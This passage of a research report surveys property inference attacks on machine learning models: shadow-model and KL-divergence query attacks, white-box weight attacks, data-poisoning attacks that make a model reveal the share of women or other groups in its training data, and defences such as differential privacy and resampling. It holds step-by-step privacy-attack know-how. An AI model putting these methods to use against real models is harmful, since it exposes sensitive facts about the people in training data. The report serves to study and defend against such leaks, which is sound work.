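The paper illustrates this with a linear regression that lacks an intercept. The true relation is Y = X + 1 plus noise, but the model has to draw its line through the origin. Because it can't start at 1, it makes up for this with a steeper slope, and the best slope depends on where the data lie. If X is equally often 1 and 3, the slope converges on 1.4. If every value of X is twice as large, it converges on 1.2. An attacker who reads the slope can tell the two populations apart, and more data only makes the slope more precise. (The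 published derivation multiplies by the scaling factor at one point where it should divide, but the slopes still differ, provided that X does not average zero.)

The same thing can happen with a property ratio, as another original calculation shows. Suppose a bank's records contain two groups, and 80% of the first group and 40% of the second repay their loans. The records show who belongs to which group, but the model is too simple to use this information and gives everyone the same prediction. If the first group makes up half the data, the model predicts

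$$0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.4 = 0.60.$$

If the first group makes up 20%, it predicts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. An attacker who knows the two repayment rates can solve for the ratio from this prediction. With 10,000 training records, chance variation in who repays makes the estimate uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points when the ratio is 50%. With a million records, the uncertainty falls to 0.12 points.

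A model flexible enough to use the group would predict 0.8 and 0.4 whatever the ratio, so it would not have this leak. Organisations with more data often train larger models, so this cause of leakage may well weaken with scale, but only because the model has improved. If the records did not show group membership at all, even the most flexible model would predict the same 0.60 or 0.48. The leak would then be of the first kind, and a larger model would not remove it.

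In the synthetic test of this second cause, the average value of each feature rose from −1 to 1 as the ratio-like quantity r went from 0 to 1, while a single network generated all the labels. The team again stopped training early to produce models that fitted badly. The attacks estimated r more accurately as the fit worsened, apart from a slight reversal in the white-box attack on the worst models. When the attacker only had to tell r = 0 from r = 1, both attacks were almost perfect at every level of fit. Early stopping is an imperfect stand-in for a wrong model because longer training would have fixed these models but cannot add a missing intercept to a regression.

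### Chance errors in a finite dataset

Even a model of the right form, trained on a property that does not affect the ideal predictions, makes small errors because its data are limited. These errors can reveal the ratio. In a linear regression with one feature, the estimated slope varies from one training set to another with a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s^2},$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of records and s² the variance of the feature. If the feature is twice as spread out in one population, the variance of the slope is four times smaller. *Distribution inference risks* points out that an unusually inaccurate slope is therefore evidence for the less spread-out population. As n grows, both variances go to zero, and the paper recommends more data as a defence against this cause, once the trainer has dealt with the other two.

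Whether the defence works depends on what the attacker knows, as a third original calculation shows. Suppose a model gives separate predictions for women and men, and the women's prediction is simply the observed rate p of some outcome among the women in the training data. If women make up a share s of n records, its variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{s\,n}.$$

The prediction is less accurate when the data includes fewer women. For p = 50% and n = 10,000, the typical error is 1.1 points if women are 20% of the data and 0.7 points if they are 50%. With a million records, the errors are ten times smaller, at 0.11 and 0.07 points. The ratio of the variances is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 at both sizes, so an attacker who knew the true rate exactly could measure the model's error and would do equally well at any n.

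Real attackers have to estimate the true rate from auxiliary data. If this estimate rests on m records of women, it adds its own variance, proportional to 1/m, to the difference that the attacker observes. The ratio of variances becomes

$$\frac{1/(0.2n) + 1/m}{1/(0.5n) + 1/m}.$$

The table gives this ratio for three attackers, with the best accuracy each could achieve in telling 20% from 50%. The last column is for a model that makes 100 independent predictions of this kind, such as one for the women in each of 100 towns, where n and m are counted per town.

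| Attacker's knowledge of the true rate | Ratio of variances | Best accuracy, one prediction | Best accuracy, 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.5 | 61% | 99.9% |
| Estimated from m = n records | 2.0 | 58% | 99% |
| Estimated from m = n/100 records | 1.03 | 50.4% | 54% |

A single prediction reveals little, but a model with many parameters gives an attacker many small clues. An attacker with as much auxiliary data as there is training data can combine these clues into a strong attack. An attacker with a hundredth as much cannot, because the uncertainty in their own estimate is much larger than the errors they are trying to measure. If the training set grows and the auxiliary data do not, the attack gradually stops working. A large company's competitor might hold comparable data, but most outsiders would not.

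Other obstacles grow with n. With a million records, the attacker has to read predictions to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which is impossible if the model returns only a label. Random starting weights also make neural networks vary, and this variation may not shrink as fast as the sampling errors.

In the synthetic experiments on this cause, the team varied the training set size from 512 to 2,048 records. Larger sets made both attacks worse at estimating r. On the easier task of telling r = 0 from r = 1, the black-box attack also became less accurate, but the white-box attack was always perfect.

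These results are hard to extend to real datasets because the attacker had an unusual amount of data. The team trained 2,048 shadow models, each on a fresh dataset as large as the target's, so the attacker had about 2,000 times as much data as the trainer. By the calculation above, an attacker with that much data should lose almost no accuracy as n grows. The attacks lost accuracy anyway, which suggests that randomness in training or the limits of the meta-classifiers also contributed. The labels had no random noise either, so the models' errors did not arise in quite the way the regression formula describes. The number of records also grew only fourfold, which leaves it far below the size of the datasets that De Cristofaro presumably had in mind.

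Theory therefore gives little reason to expect a large classifier that fits its data well to strongly leak a property that makes no difference to the best predictions, unless the attacker has a great deal of auxiliary data. If the property isn't reflected at all in the features or labels, an attacker can't infer it at any size, because the training data look the same whatever proportion of records have the property.

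### Models that reproduce their data

This argument applies to classifiers, which can be perfect without reflecting how common each kind of record is, but not to generative models. A perfect generator has to produce each kind of record as often as it occurs in the training data, so attackers can estimate these proportions by counting records of each kind in the model's output. They have done this with image generators and language models since 2021.

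The precision of the count depends on the number of outputs. With k outputs and a true ratio α, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{k}}.$$

For a ratio of 50%, this is about 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 outputs and 0.35 points with 20,000. These too are original calculations and assume an ideal generator. The formula does not include the size of the training set. In Suri and Evans's terms, 2,000 outputs from such a generator are equivalent to 2,000 records, as long as the training set is much larger than that.

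Wang and colleagues observe that attacks that count a generator's outputs assume the generated distribution reflects the private one. This assumption is the weak point. If the share of women in the generator's output is 4 percentage points too high, the attacker's estimate will be 4 points too high however many samples they collect. More training data may help the attacker by making the generator more faithful.

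De Cristofaro's objection about useful models applies especially to generators, whose purpose is to imitate their data, including its proportions. If the owner wants to keep those proportions secret, they have to change the training data or the output, because a better model will reproduce the proportions more exactly.

### Why membership inference is different

Membership inference usually becomes harder as datasets grow, since each record has less influence. In the bank example, replacing one record changes the model's single prediction by at most 1/n, which is 0.1 points with 1,000 records and 0.0001 points with a million. Changing the first group's share from 50% to 20% moves the prediction by 12 points at either size. (Large neural networks can still memorise unusual records, so the average case is a poor guide to the risk for a person whose record is unlike the others.)

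Salem and colleagues proved that protection against either attack does not imply protection against the other. They also proved that a defence can fail against property inference even if it hides which of two datasets differing in one record the trainer used, as differential privacy aims to do.

For example, suppose a hospital publishes only the share of its 10,000 patients who have HIV. One patient's record can change this share by at most 0.01 percentage points. Adding random noise with an average size of 0.1 points is enough for differential privacy with ε = 0.1, a strict setting. By a bound that Salem and colleagues cite, someone trying to tell apart two datasets that differ in one patient's record then has an advantage of at most 0.05. Yet everyone learns the share to within about 0.1 points, and with more patients the hospital could give the same guarantee with less noise.

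Membership inference and property inference are easy to confuse in experiments. Salem and colleagues analysed a published test of membership inference in which the trainer picks one of several populations and draws all the training data from it. The attacker then receives a record and has to say whether it comes from the training set or from a different population. They proved that the attacker's advantage is at most the greatest advantage in ordinary membership inference plus the greatest advantage in telling two of the populations apart.

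Suppose the populations are the patients of two hospitals, one in a city with many young people and one in a retirement town. An attacker who works out that the model was trained on patients from the retirement town can tell that a 20-year-old's record probably was not in the training set, without detecting any trace of an individual record. The advantage from detecting individual records will usually shrink as the training set grows, but the advantage from identifying the population need not. If an attack keeps succeeding on large datasets in a test like this, it may be inferring a property of the population rather than the membership of a record.

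## 2021 to 2023: tests on centrally trained classifiers

When De Cristofaro posed the question in 2020, all known attacks on centrally trained models relied on reading the weights of small models. The next few papers used queries instead, extended the attacks to image and graph networks, and tested many more pairs of ratios. They also showed that part of the earlier success came from how researchers had set up their experiments.

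### Queries to a pooled model

Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied organisations that pool their data to train one model. Two banks, for example, might build a joint detector of suspicious transactions. Cryptographic methods let them train it without showing each other any records or exchanging the updates that Melis and colleagues had exploited. Each bank can only query the finished model. An attacker is therefore in the same position as with a centrally trained model, except that the attacker contributed some of the data. Zhang and colleagues also tested models trained on a single owner's data.

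Their attack follows the shadow-model method but uses predictions as features. The attacker sends the same set of up to 1,000 records to each of 100 shadow models and joins the probabilities each model returns into one list. A meta-classifier, often just a logistic regression, learns how this list varies with the property ratio. The paper calls the attack black-box, but it is grey-box by this report's definitions.

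The datasets and models were small. Each party contributed 2,000 census or hospital records, 1,000 reviews of doctors, 200 records of crime in US communities, or 5,000 products from a graph of Amazon purchases. The models were logistic regressions, networks with one hidden layer of 12 or 20 neurons, and small text and graph networks. In each setting the team attacked models trained with 100 victim datasets, half with a ratio of 33% and half with 67%. The attacker's own data always had a ratio of 33%, so the pooled training sets had ratios of 33% or 50%, a smaller gap than between the victim datasets.

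The attack guessed the victim's ratio correctly 61% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. Deleting the sensitive column before training lowered this range only to 59% to 96%. From a model that predicted education level using census data without the sex column, the attack identified which sex dominated the victim's records in 81% of cases. From a model that predicted review scores, it identified the dominant medical specialty in 74% of cases. Zhang and colleagues classed both properties as uncorrelated with the label.

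A more controlled test gave a different result. The team added an artificial attribute to the census and hospital data and chose what it would correlate with. When it correlated with the label, the attack on single-owner models was right at least 89% of the time. When it correlated with some of the other features but not with the label, the attack on neural networks was right 49% to 56% of the time, which is about chance. (Logistic regressions with only three input features still leaked, with up to 86% accuracy.)

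The two results probably differ because sex, like patching in the mining detector, can change the best predictions even when it is uncorrelated with the label. For example, the same occupation and working hours may suggest a different level of education for a woman than for a man. The artificial attribute had no such real-world relationships. The team created its correlations by overwriting existing features, which would also have weakened any link between those features and the label.

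When the meta-classifier had to choose among five possible shares of women in the census data, from 10% to 90%, it was right 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another experiment, the attacker had access to the model before and after a new party joined. By estimating the share of women each time, the attacker could tell which sex dominated the new party's records in 63% to 87% of cases. An outsider who keeps old versions of a centrally trained model can therefore make some of the before-and-after comparisons that make collaborative learning so revealing.

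### Faces, X-rays and graphs

*Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo, 2021) tested whether larger models leak more information about their training data, as one might expect because they have more room to store it. The team used nine network designs to detect whether a person's mouth is open. Each had one to three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, and one to three fully connected layers. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, all had fewer than a million weights. For each design, the team trained 1,800 models, each on 2,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity pictures. They used 1,500 of the models to train the attack, 100 to tune it and 200 to test it.

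The attacker had to determine from a model's weights whether at least 70% of the training photographs showed men. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 80%, with most designs below 67%, and had no clear relation to the number of weights. The test was hard partly because the ratios varied continuously, so the attacker had to distinguish a training set with 69% men from one with 71%. The meta-classifier was also a plain network that did not account for the interchangeability of neurons.

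In another respect, the test was too easy because its training sets overlapped. All 1,800 came from the same pool, so each photograph appeared in about 18 of them on average, and the attack's training models and test models shared many photographs. Suri and Evans showed how much such overlap can matter. They first reproduced a result from Ganju and colleagues, whose attack distinguished census models trained on 38% women from those trained on 65% women with 97% accuracy. They then gave the attacker and the trainer separate records, and kept the training set size and label proportions the same at both ratios. Accuracy fell to 62%, so most of the original success had apparently come from other differences between the datasets.

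An experiment on detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, showed the same problem. The property was how tightly the computers in the training graphs clustered together. With shared data, the attack was almost perfect using only ten models. With separate data, the meta-classifier was right 51% of the time, and a simple comparison of the target's accuracy on the two kinds of graph was right 63% of the time.

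With these precautions, Suri and Evans attacked 1,000 target models at each ratio. To read the weights of image networks, they extended the method that treats neurons as an unordered set. They kept the weights within each convolutional filter in a fixed order, because each weight corresponds to a position in the image, but treated the filters in a layer as an unordered set, because reordering them doesn't change what the network computes. The largest image network, trained from scratch on CelebA, had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

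The table shows the smallest difference in ratio that their best attack detected with at least 75% accuracy, and the typical error when a meta-classifier estimated the ratio directly. The typical errors are square roots of the reported mean squared errors, so they weight large errors more heavily than mean absolute errors would.

| Model's task | Property ratio | Target's training records | Smallest difference detected | Typical error of direct estimate |
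|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict income | Women | 3,200 | 50 points | 23 points |
| Predict income | White people | 1,800 | 60 points | 30 points |
| Detect smiles | Women | 36,000 | 50 points | 17 points |
| Tell men from women | Young people | 18,800 | 60 points | 22 points |
| Judge age from hand X-rays | Girls and women | 3,600 | 20 points | 3 points |

Always guessing 50% would give a typical error of about 32 points in the first four rows and 20 in the last, where the ratios covered a narrower range. The attack therefore learned almost nothing about race in the census data and a moderate amount about the photographs, but it estimated the share of X-rays from female patients very precisely. Suri and Evans could not explain why the X-rays leaked so much more than the other data. The number of records does not explain it, since the photographs leaked much less despite outnumbering the X-rays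 ten to one.

Models trained on graphs also leaked a great deal. One target, a four-layer network that assigns computer-science papers to subject areas, was trained on a citation graph with 97,000 papers. The attacker tried to estimate the average number of citation links per paper, which the team varied from 9 to 17 by removing papers with many or few links. The estimates were typically off by about 0.6 links. A graph network combines each paper's features with those of the papers it is linked to, so the number of links directly affects what the network learns from. But removing highly cited papers also changes the mix of papers, and the attack may have detected that as well.

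### Comparing the target's predictions with those of shadow models

Inferring the ratio from model weights takes a lot of computation. The attacks above needed 800 shadow models per ratio, plus a meta-classifier trained on their weights. In 2022 Suri and colleagues, including Evans, introduced a grey-box attack that needs fewer shadow models and no meta-classifier. It assumes that models trained on data with the same ratio should make similar predictions. To decide whether the training data was 50% or 20% women, the attacker proceeds as follows.

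1. Train 50 shadow models on data with 50% women and 50 on data with 20%.
2. Gather test records, half from each kind of data, and obtain the probabilities that the target and every shadow model assign to each label.
3. Measure how far each shadow model N is from the target M, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero if they are identical. The attack averages it over the test records x:

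$$D(N\,\|\,M)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_c N(x)_c \log\frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c}\Big],$$

   where N(x)_c is the probability that N assigns to label c.

4. Form pairs with one shadow model from each ratio. Each pair votes for the ratio whose model is closer to the target, and the vote counts for more if the difference is large.
5. Combine the votes. There are 2,500 possible pairs, and the attack uses a random 80% of them.

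For example, suppose the target model gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a smile. A shadow model whose training data is 50% women gives 72%, and one whose training data is 20% women gives 60%. Their divergences from the target are about 0.001 and 0.023, so this pair counts as a vote for 50%. The attack averages over many photographs because a single one is weak evidence.

Suri and colleagues attribute the attack's success to its use of pairs, but this seems doubtful, at least for the basic formula. If the attacker adds up the differences over all pairs, the total depends only on the average divergence at each ratio, so the pairing has no effect. The version they ran rescales the differences before voting, so pairing may matter a little there. A more likely explanation is that the attack has no meta-classifier to train. The meta-classifier of Zhang and colleagues has to learn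 from about 100 examples, each with hundreds or thousands of probabilities, so it can easily overfit to noise.

The next table shows the KL attack's accuracy in distinguishing a ratio of 50% from one of 20%. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. For most datasets, the team attacked 250 target models per ratio and repeated each experiment five times. The last column gives results for the white-box attack, which used 800 shadow models per ratio.

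| Data and task | Property | KL attack | n_leaked for KL attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income | Women | 89.8% | 2.1 | 78.6% |
| Census: income | White people | 92.4% | 2.7 | 74.2% |
| Texas hospitals: procedure | Women | 89.3% | 2.0 | 50.0% |
| Texas hospitals: procedure | White people | 86.8% | 1.7 | 50.0% |
| Texas hospitals: procedure | Hispanic people | 78.4% | 0.8 | 50.0% |
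| CelebA: smile | Women | 89.6% | 2.1 | 57.6% |
| CelebA: sex | Young people | 86.4% | 1.6 | 81.0% |
| CelebA: open mouth | High cheekbones | 84.6% | 1.4 | 95.8% |
| CelebA: open mouth | Wavy hair | 56.8% | below 0.1 | 92.0% |
| Hand X-rays: age | Girls and women | 99.9% | 20.1 | 99.4% |

On the same census, hospital and photograph tests, the method of Zhang and colleagues never exceeded 58%. Datasets that had looked safe had therefore resisted only weak attacks. The clearest case is the Texas records, which the paper's discussion describes as leaking almost nothing. That is true for every earlier attack but contradicts the paper's own results for the KL attack.

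The white-box column is often lower because it is hard for a meta-classifier to learn from weights, not because the weights contain less information. An attacker who has the weights can also run queries, and so could use whichever method works better.

Even so, most of these leaks are modest, since an n_leaked of about 2 is low and 50% and 20% are far apart. The citation graph was again an exception, as the attack distinguished an average of 13 links from an average of 10 with 99.9% accuracy, for an n_leaked of 58.5.

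### Wavy hair and open mouths

The CelebA tests bear most directly on De Cristofaro's condition that a property be unrelated to the task. Suri and colleagues chose four task-property pairs with correlations of about 0, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. They compared a ratio of 50% with ten others, from 0% to 100%, and averaged the KL attack's accuracy.

| Task and property | Correlation | KL attack, average | White-box attack, average |
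|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, wavy hair | about 0 | 62.1% | 86.1% |
| Smile, women | 0.14 | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| Sex, young people | 0.28 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Open mouth, high cheekbones | 0.42 | 76.7% | 88.6% |

Correlation does not predict leakage well. The KL attack did worse at a correlation of 0.42 than at 0.14. Swapping the task and the property in the X-ray data raised the average from 94.5% to 99.8% without changing the correlation. After the swap, the model predicted sex and the attacker inferred the share of younger patients. Suri and colleagues conclude that the risk is substantial whenever the correlation isn't zero. They reason that when it is zero, training doesn't lead the model to use the property.

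That reasoning fits the KL attack, which could barely detect wavy hair, but not the white-box attack, which distinguished 50% wavy hair from 20% with 92.0% accuracy. The white-box attack seems to be the kind De Cristofaro was looking for, because the training is centralised and wavy hair appears in some photographs of both classes and has almost no correlation with the label.

The theory of leakage may explain why queries failed. A photograph usually shows whether the mouth is open, so the best prediction doesn't depend on the proportion of people in the training set with wavy hair, and a good detector's answers should hardly depend on it. Its weights still might, because each training update depends on the features of the records used in it. The network could therefore keep traces of the hair in its training photographs in weights that have little effect on its answers. This explanation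 is untested, but it matters for scale because better predictions would not necessarily remove such traces.

The result covers only one property in one dataset. The network had eight layers, the attacker trained 800 shadow models per ratio, and the attack only had to choose between two known ratios. The comparable CelebA training sets in the earlier paper had 18,800 and 36,000 photographs. Within these limits, the answer to the task-independence part of the 2020 question is yes for attackers who can see the weights, but the evidence on the same property is close to a no for those who can only send queries.

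### When the attacker knows less

An outsider rarely knows how a company built its model, so Suri and colleagues tested shadow models of a different kind from the target. The property to infer was the share of women in census data. With a two-layer neural network as the target, the KL attack averaged 82.5% with shadow models of the same design and 82.7% with three-layer networks. It fell to 69.7% with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and to 56.6% with linear models. An attacker therefore needs to roughly match the target's complexity, but not its exact design.

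Simple target models leaked more. When both sides used linear models, the attack was always right, and when both used random forests, it averaged 95.1% accuracy. This fits the theory that a model too simple for its data leaks the ratio. In synthetic tests, Zhang and colleagues also found that logistic regressions leaked more than neural networks. Small, easily explained models are common in banking and medicine, and they may deserve more concern than the large networks that get most of the attention.

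Image classifiers often start from a feature extractor, a network that someone else has already trained to turn pictures into useful measurements. For the X-rays, the attack's average accuracy was 96.7% when the attacker and the trainer used the same extractor and 91.2% when they did not. The drop was larger when the attack inferred the share of women in a smile detector's photographs. Accuracy was 85.3% when the attacker trained the same kind of network as the detector from scratch, and 71.0% when the attacker used a ready-made extractor to save effort.

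Hiding the probabilities gives only partial protection. If the target returns just a label, the attacker can treat it as a probability of 99% for that label and run the same attack. With only labels, the averages fell from 82.5% to 77.3% for women in the census, from 85.3% to 77.8% for women in the smile detector, and from 99.8% to 96.3% for age in the X-rays. Querying ten slightly altered copies of each record and averaging the labels then raised the averages by one to three points.

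The KL attack can also work with few shadow models. With only five per ratio, it averaged 73.0% on women in the census and 97.3% on age in the X-rays. With 400, it reached 89.7% and 99.8%.

The attacker needs suitable data. In all these experiments the auxiliary records came from the same source as the target's but were fewer: at most half as many for the X-rays, a third as many for the photographs and a quarter as many for the census. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they cut the auxiliary data from 10,000 records to 4,000. An attacker who had to collect photographs elsewhere, with different lighting and people, would presumably do worse still, but Suri and colleagues left that case to future work.

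### Why noise fails and resampling helps

Suri and colleagues tried to defend the census classifiers with differential privacy, adding noise to each training update. This seemed to help at first, as the attack's average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3% with a privacy parameter ε of 1, and to 73.4% with a much stricter ε of 0.12.

However, the attacker's shadow models were trained without this noise, so they no longer resembled the target. When the attacker trained them with the same noise, average accuracy rose to 86.4% and 91.5%, higher than with no defence. An attacker could realistically do this, because organisations often publish their privacy settings. As the theory predicts, the noise hides single records but not proportions. It also makes the model fit its data less well, which may be why leakage increased.

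Other kinds of noise worked only by damaging the model:

- **Wrong labels.** Flipping 20% of the training labels reduced the attack's average from 82.5% to 78.9% on the census and from 99.8% to 95.7% on the X-rays. Flipping 40% brought the census figure down to 70.0%, at a cost of three points of the model's own accuracy. The same treatment made a CelebA classifier almost useless.
- **Adversarial training.** This teaches a model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. On the smile detector, mild and moderate versions raised the attack's average from 85.3% to 86.8% and 88.3%. The strongest version cut it to 58.9%, but the detector's accuracy also fell, from 91.6% to 75.7%.

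Across their experiments, Suri and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to leak more, with a correlation above 0.55 between a model's accuracy and n_leaked. They also followed the smile detector during training. Leakage was already high after one pass through the data, rose as the model improved, and fell once the model began to overfit, meaning that it fitted its training records at the expense of new ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if property inference relied on memorised records, and it gives no reason to think that a well-trained model is safe. Overfitting is still a poor defence, because it makes membership inference easier.

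Simple models seem to be an exception because they leak heavily without being especially accurate, but their leakage has a different cause. A linear model leaks because its fit must compromise between groups, whereas a flexible model leaks more as it learns more about the population.

Resampling works because it changes the ratio before training. Suppose a company has records of 7,000 women and 3,000 men and wants to hide the imbalance. It can discard 4,000 of the women's records at random, or repeat men's records until the numbers match. Either way, the model trains on balanced data, and an attacker who infers 50% learns nothing about the original ratio. Discarding records reduced the KL attack's average to 56.7% on the census, 59.1% on the X-rays and 53.7% on the smile detector. The models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

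An attacker who knows about the defence can discard records in the same way when training shadow models, and so learn to distinguish data that someone has balanced from data that was already balanced. This raised the average to 80.4% on the census and 64.7% on the smile detector, but it failed on the X-rays. One possible clue is the size of the dataset, since discarding records makes it smaller. Training on a fixed number of records, whatever the original ratio, might remove that clue, but Suri and colleagues did not test this.

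Resampling also requires the owner to know which property to hide, and it becomes impractical if there are many properties. On the X-rays, it raised the precision of the model's predictions for some groups and lowered it for others, by as much as 20%.

Stock (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions for the Protection of Training Data*, examined a defence that alters the finished weights. The defence worked only against attackers the defender had anticipated, because traces of the property were spread across much of the network. Stock also developed a query attack that estimates the ratio directly. In the best case, its estimates accounted for 86% of the variation in the true ratios (an R² of 0.86). If those ratios were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the typical error would be about 11 percentage points.

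### Larger networks since 2025

None of the experiments up to 2022 used a model close to the size of a modern image classifier. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used designs, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19, whose standard versions have between about 8 million and 144 million weights. The training sets were parts of CelebA and of two collections of 60,000 pictures, one of animals and vehicles and one of places. The attacker queried 100 models in each setting and had to distinguish a 50:50 ratio from a 20:80 ratio.

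| Data | Property | Accuracy of query attack | With added measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Share of animals | 85–89% | 91–96% |
| Places | Share of indoor or outdoor scenes | 62–75% | 75–83% |
| CelebA | Share with arched eyebrows | 51–54% | 60–63% |

The added measurements record how much one must alter each test image to change the model's prediction. This amount varies with the training ratio. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, these measurements improved the attack as much as training at least 300 extra shadow models would have.

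The first two properties follow from the labels. A model that recognises cats and lorries must distinguish pictures of animals from other pictures, so inferring the share of animals amounts to inferring how common each class was. By De Cristofaro's standard, this is weak evidence of a breach. Arched eyebrows are the only property here that the labels do not determine, since the CelebA models predicted high cheekbones and neckties. The basic attack on this property did no better than guessing. With 100 test models, the standard error is about five percentage points, so even the improved figures are only two to three standard errors above 50%.

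This does not show that larger networks are safe. Liu and colleagues used essentially the same method as Zhang and colleagues, and that method also came close to chance on CelebA when Suri and colleagues tried it on a much smaller network. The KL attack then succeeded on three of the same four properties. One of Liu and colleagues' own results also suggests that larger networks can be vulnerable. When they trained ResNet18 on CelebA with differential privacy, the noise again provided no protection, and the basic attack on eyebrows rose from 51% to between 71% and 74%.

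Training sets have grown less than networks. Where the papers state the numbers, the classifiers learned from a few hundred to some tens of thousands of records, or from graphs with roughly 10,000 to 140,000 nodes. The later census experiments may have used more, up to about 200,000 records, judging by the value Suri and colleagues chose for δ, a differential privacy parameter that practitioners usually set below one divided by the number of records. None of these studies varied only the size of a real dataset, so they cannot show whether leakage fades as the data grow.

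Large tests are scarce partly because of the computation they require. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) identifies the training of shadow models as a major obstacle to attacks on large targets, and proposes reducing the computation by having the shadow models share components. Wang and colleagues noted in September 2026 that most work on property inference still concerned classifiers, so a lack of interest in classifiers does not explain the shortage of large tests.

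White-box attacks require even more computation. Liu and colleagues considered them too demanding for networks of the size they studied, so they only queried the models. Their test on eyebrows therefore does not show whether the weights of a large classifier contain the kind of trace that Suri and colleagues found for wavy hair.

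## 2021 to 2026: attackers who can influence training

Most of the attacks on classifiers described so far assume that the attacker can only study a finished model. But many organisations train on records they did not create, such as scraped web pages, purchased datasets, or reports from users. Anyone who supplies some of these records can choose them so that the model reveals more about the rest, a technique called data poisoning.

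In this setting, one party holds all the data and trains the model, as in centralised training, so the attacker sees no updates or intermediate versions. But the attacker contributes some of the data, as in collaborative learning. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of small companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company could add misleading emails to find out whether its competitors' emails are mostly negative in tone. Cryptographic methods that hide the companies' emails from each other don't prevent this, because they cannot check that the emails are genuine.

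### Making an irrelevant property matter

In theory, a good classifier should leak little about a property that doesn't affect the best predictions, so Chase and colleagues make the property affect them. The attacker adds records that have the property and all carry the same label, which teaches the model to link the two. The strength of this link depends on how many genuine records with the property contradict it, which is the number the attacker wants to know.

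Let p be the share of the training set that the attacker supplies, t the property ratio among the genuine records, and q the original probability of the chosen label for a certain kind of record with the property. After the attacker's additions, the probability becomes

$$q' = \frac{p + t(1-p)\,q}{p + t(1-p)}.$$

As an original illustration, suppose a model predicts whether people have high incomes, and 40% of those with the property do. The training set has 900 genuine records, and an attacker adds 100 that have the property and are labelled "high income". If 30% of the genuine records have the property, that is 270 records, 108 of them with high incomes. The additions raise this to 208 out of 370, or 56%, so the model's best prediction for someone with the property is "high". If 70% have the property, the figure is 352 out of 730, or 48%, and the best prediction is "low". Without the additions,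 it would be 40% in both cases.

The label changes only for people about whom the model was already unsure, which in this example means that q is between about 31% and 42%. Chase and colleagues proved that the attack works if enough records fall into such a range and the learning algorithm's predictions are close to the best possible on both clean and altered data. The formula for q′ does not include the size of the training set. If p stays fixed, more data makes the attack more reliable because it brings the model closer to the best possible predictions.

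The attack is harder when the correct label is nearly always obvious, as it often is in photographs. If q is close to zero, the label changes only if the added records outnumber the genuine ones with the property. The attacker would have to supply about 23% of the training set for a property with a ratio of 30%, and about 1% for a property with a ratio of 1%.

### The first tests

Chase and colleagues tested the attack on models that predicted income from US census records and models that detected spam in emails from the energy company Enron. Most of the target models were logistic regressions, trained on 1,000 census records or 2,000 emails. The attacker saw only the predicted labels, but knew the training algorithm and had auxiliary data from the same source.

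The attack targeted five properties, including whether 5% or 10% of the emails had a negative tone. The filter was never given a measure of tone, but tone can be inferred from an email's words. When the attacker altered about 10% of the training set, the attack's accuracy was around 90% or higher for all five properties. The next table compares the attack on census data with the version of Ganju and colleagues' white-box attack that sorts neurons into a standard order.

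| Property | Ratios compared | White-box attack, no added records | Query attack, no added records | Query attack with added records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attribute | 5% and 15% | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% added) |
| Women | 40% and 60% | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% added) |
| Black people | 10% and 25% | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% added) |

The first row is the most informative. The random attribute was an extra column of yes-or-no values unrelated to income or anything else in the data. Adding 5% roughly doubles the number of records with the attribute if its ratio is 5%, but increases it by only about a third if the ratio is 15%. By the formula above, the best prediction changes for everyone with the attribute when the ratio is 5%, but only for people whose income was already uncertain when it is 15%. The attack's perfect accuracy is therefore unsurprising.

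The attack's 99% accuracy for women is harder to explain. With 3% added, the best prediction should change only for people whose original probability of a high income was between about 46% and 47%, which is a very weak signal to detect from labels alone. Other researchers later measured a much lower accuracy for the same attack.

Deeper networks leaked less. With 1,000 training records, attack accuracy was 100% against a network with one hidden layer and 81% against one with five. It rose to 92% when the five-layer network had 10,000 training records, but the attacker also used 1,000 shadow models instead of 600, so the extra data may not explain the whole increase. In a separate test with training sets of 100 to 1,500 records, accuracy rose with training set size, as the theory predicts.

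Adding too many records can also make the attack less accurate. In one test on the emails, the attack's accuracy started to fall when the added share reached about 30%. If every record came from the attacker, the model would contain no information about anyone else's data. A large share also makes the attack easier to notice. The altered models applied the attacker's label more often than they should have, and an owner who inspected the training data might spot the mislabelled records. Chase and colleagues expect differential privacy to help only by making the model less accurate.

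The random attribute meets De Cristofaro's requirement of task independence more clearly than wavy hair or the other properties in the passive tests. But the result does not show that an ordinary classifier leaks such an attribute, because both attacks did about as well as guessing when the attacker added nothing to the training data. The attacker created the link between the attribute and income, so the attribute was no longer independent of the task in the data used for training.

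It is also debatable whether this setting counts as "non collaborative". A company that contributes to a joint spam filter is a collaborator in the ordinary sense. But someone who publishes web pages that an AI developer later scrapes has no agreement with the developer and sees only the finished model, so their position is much closer to the centralised case.

### Fewer models and fewer added records

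The attack by Chase and colleagues needed up to about 500 shadow models for its best results when the attacker added only a small share of the training data. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to at most four per ratio by using a model's output probabilities instead of just its labels.

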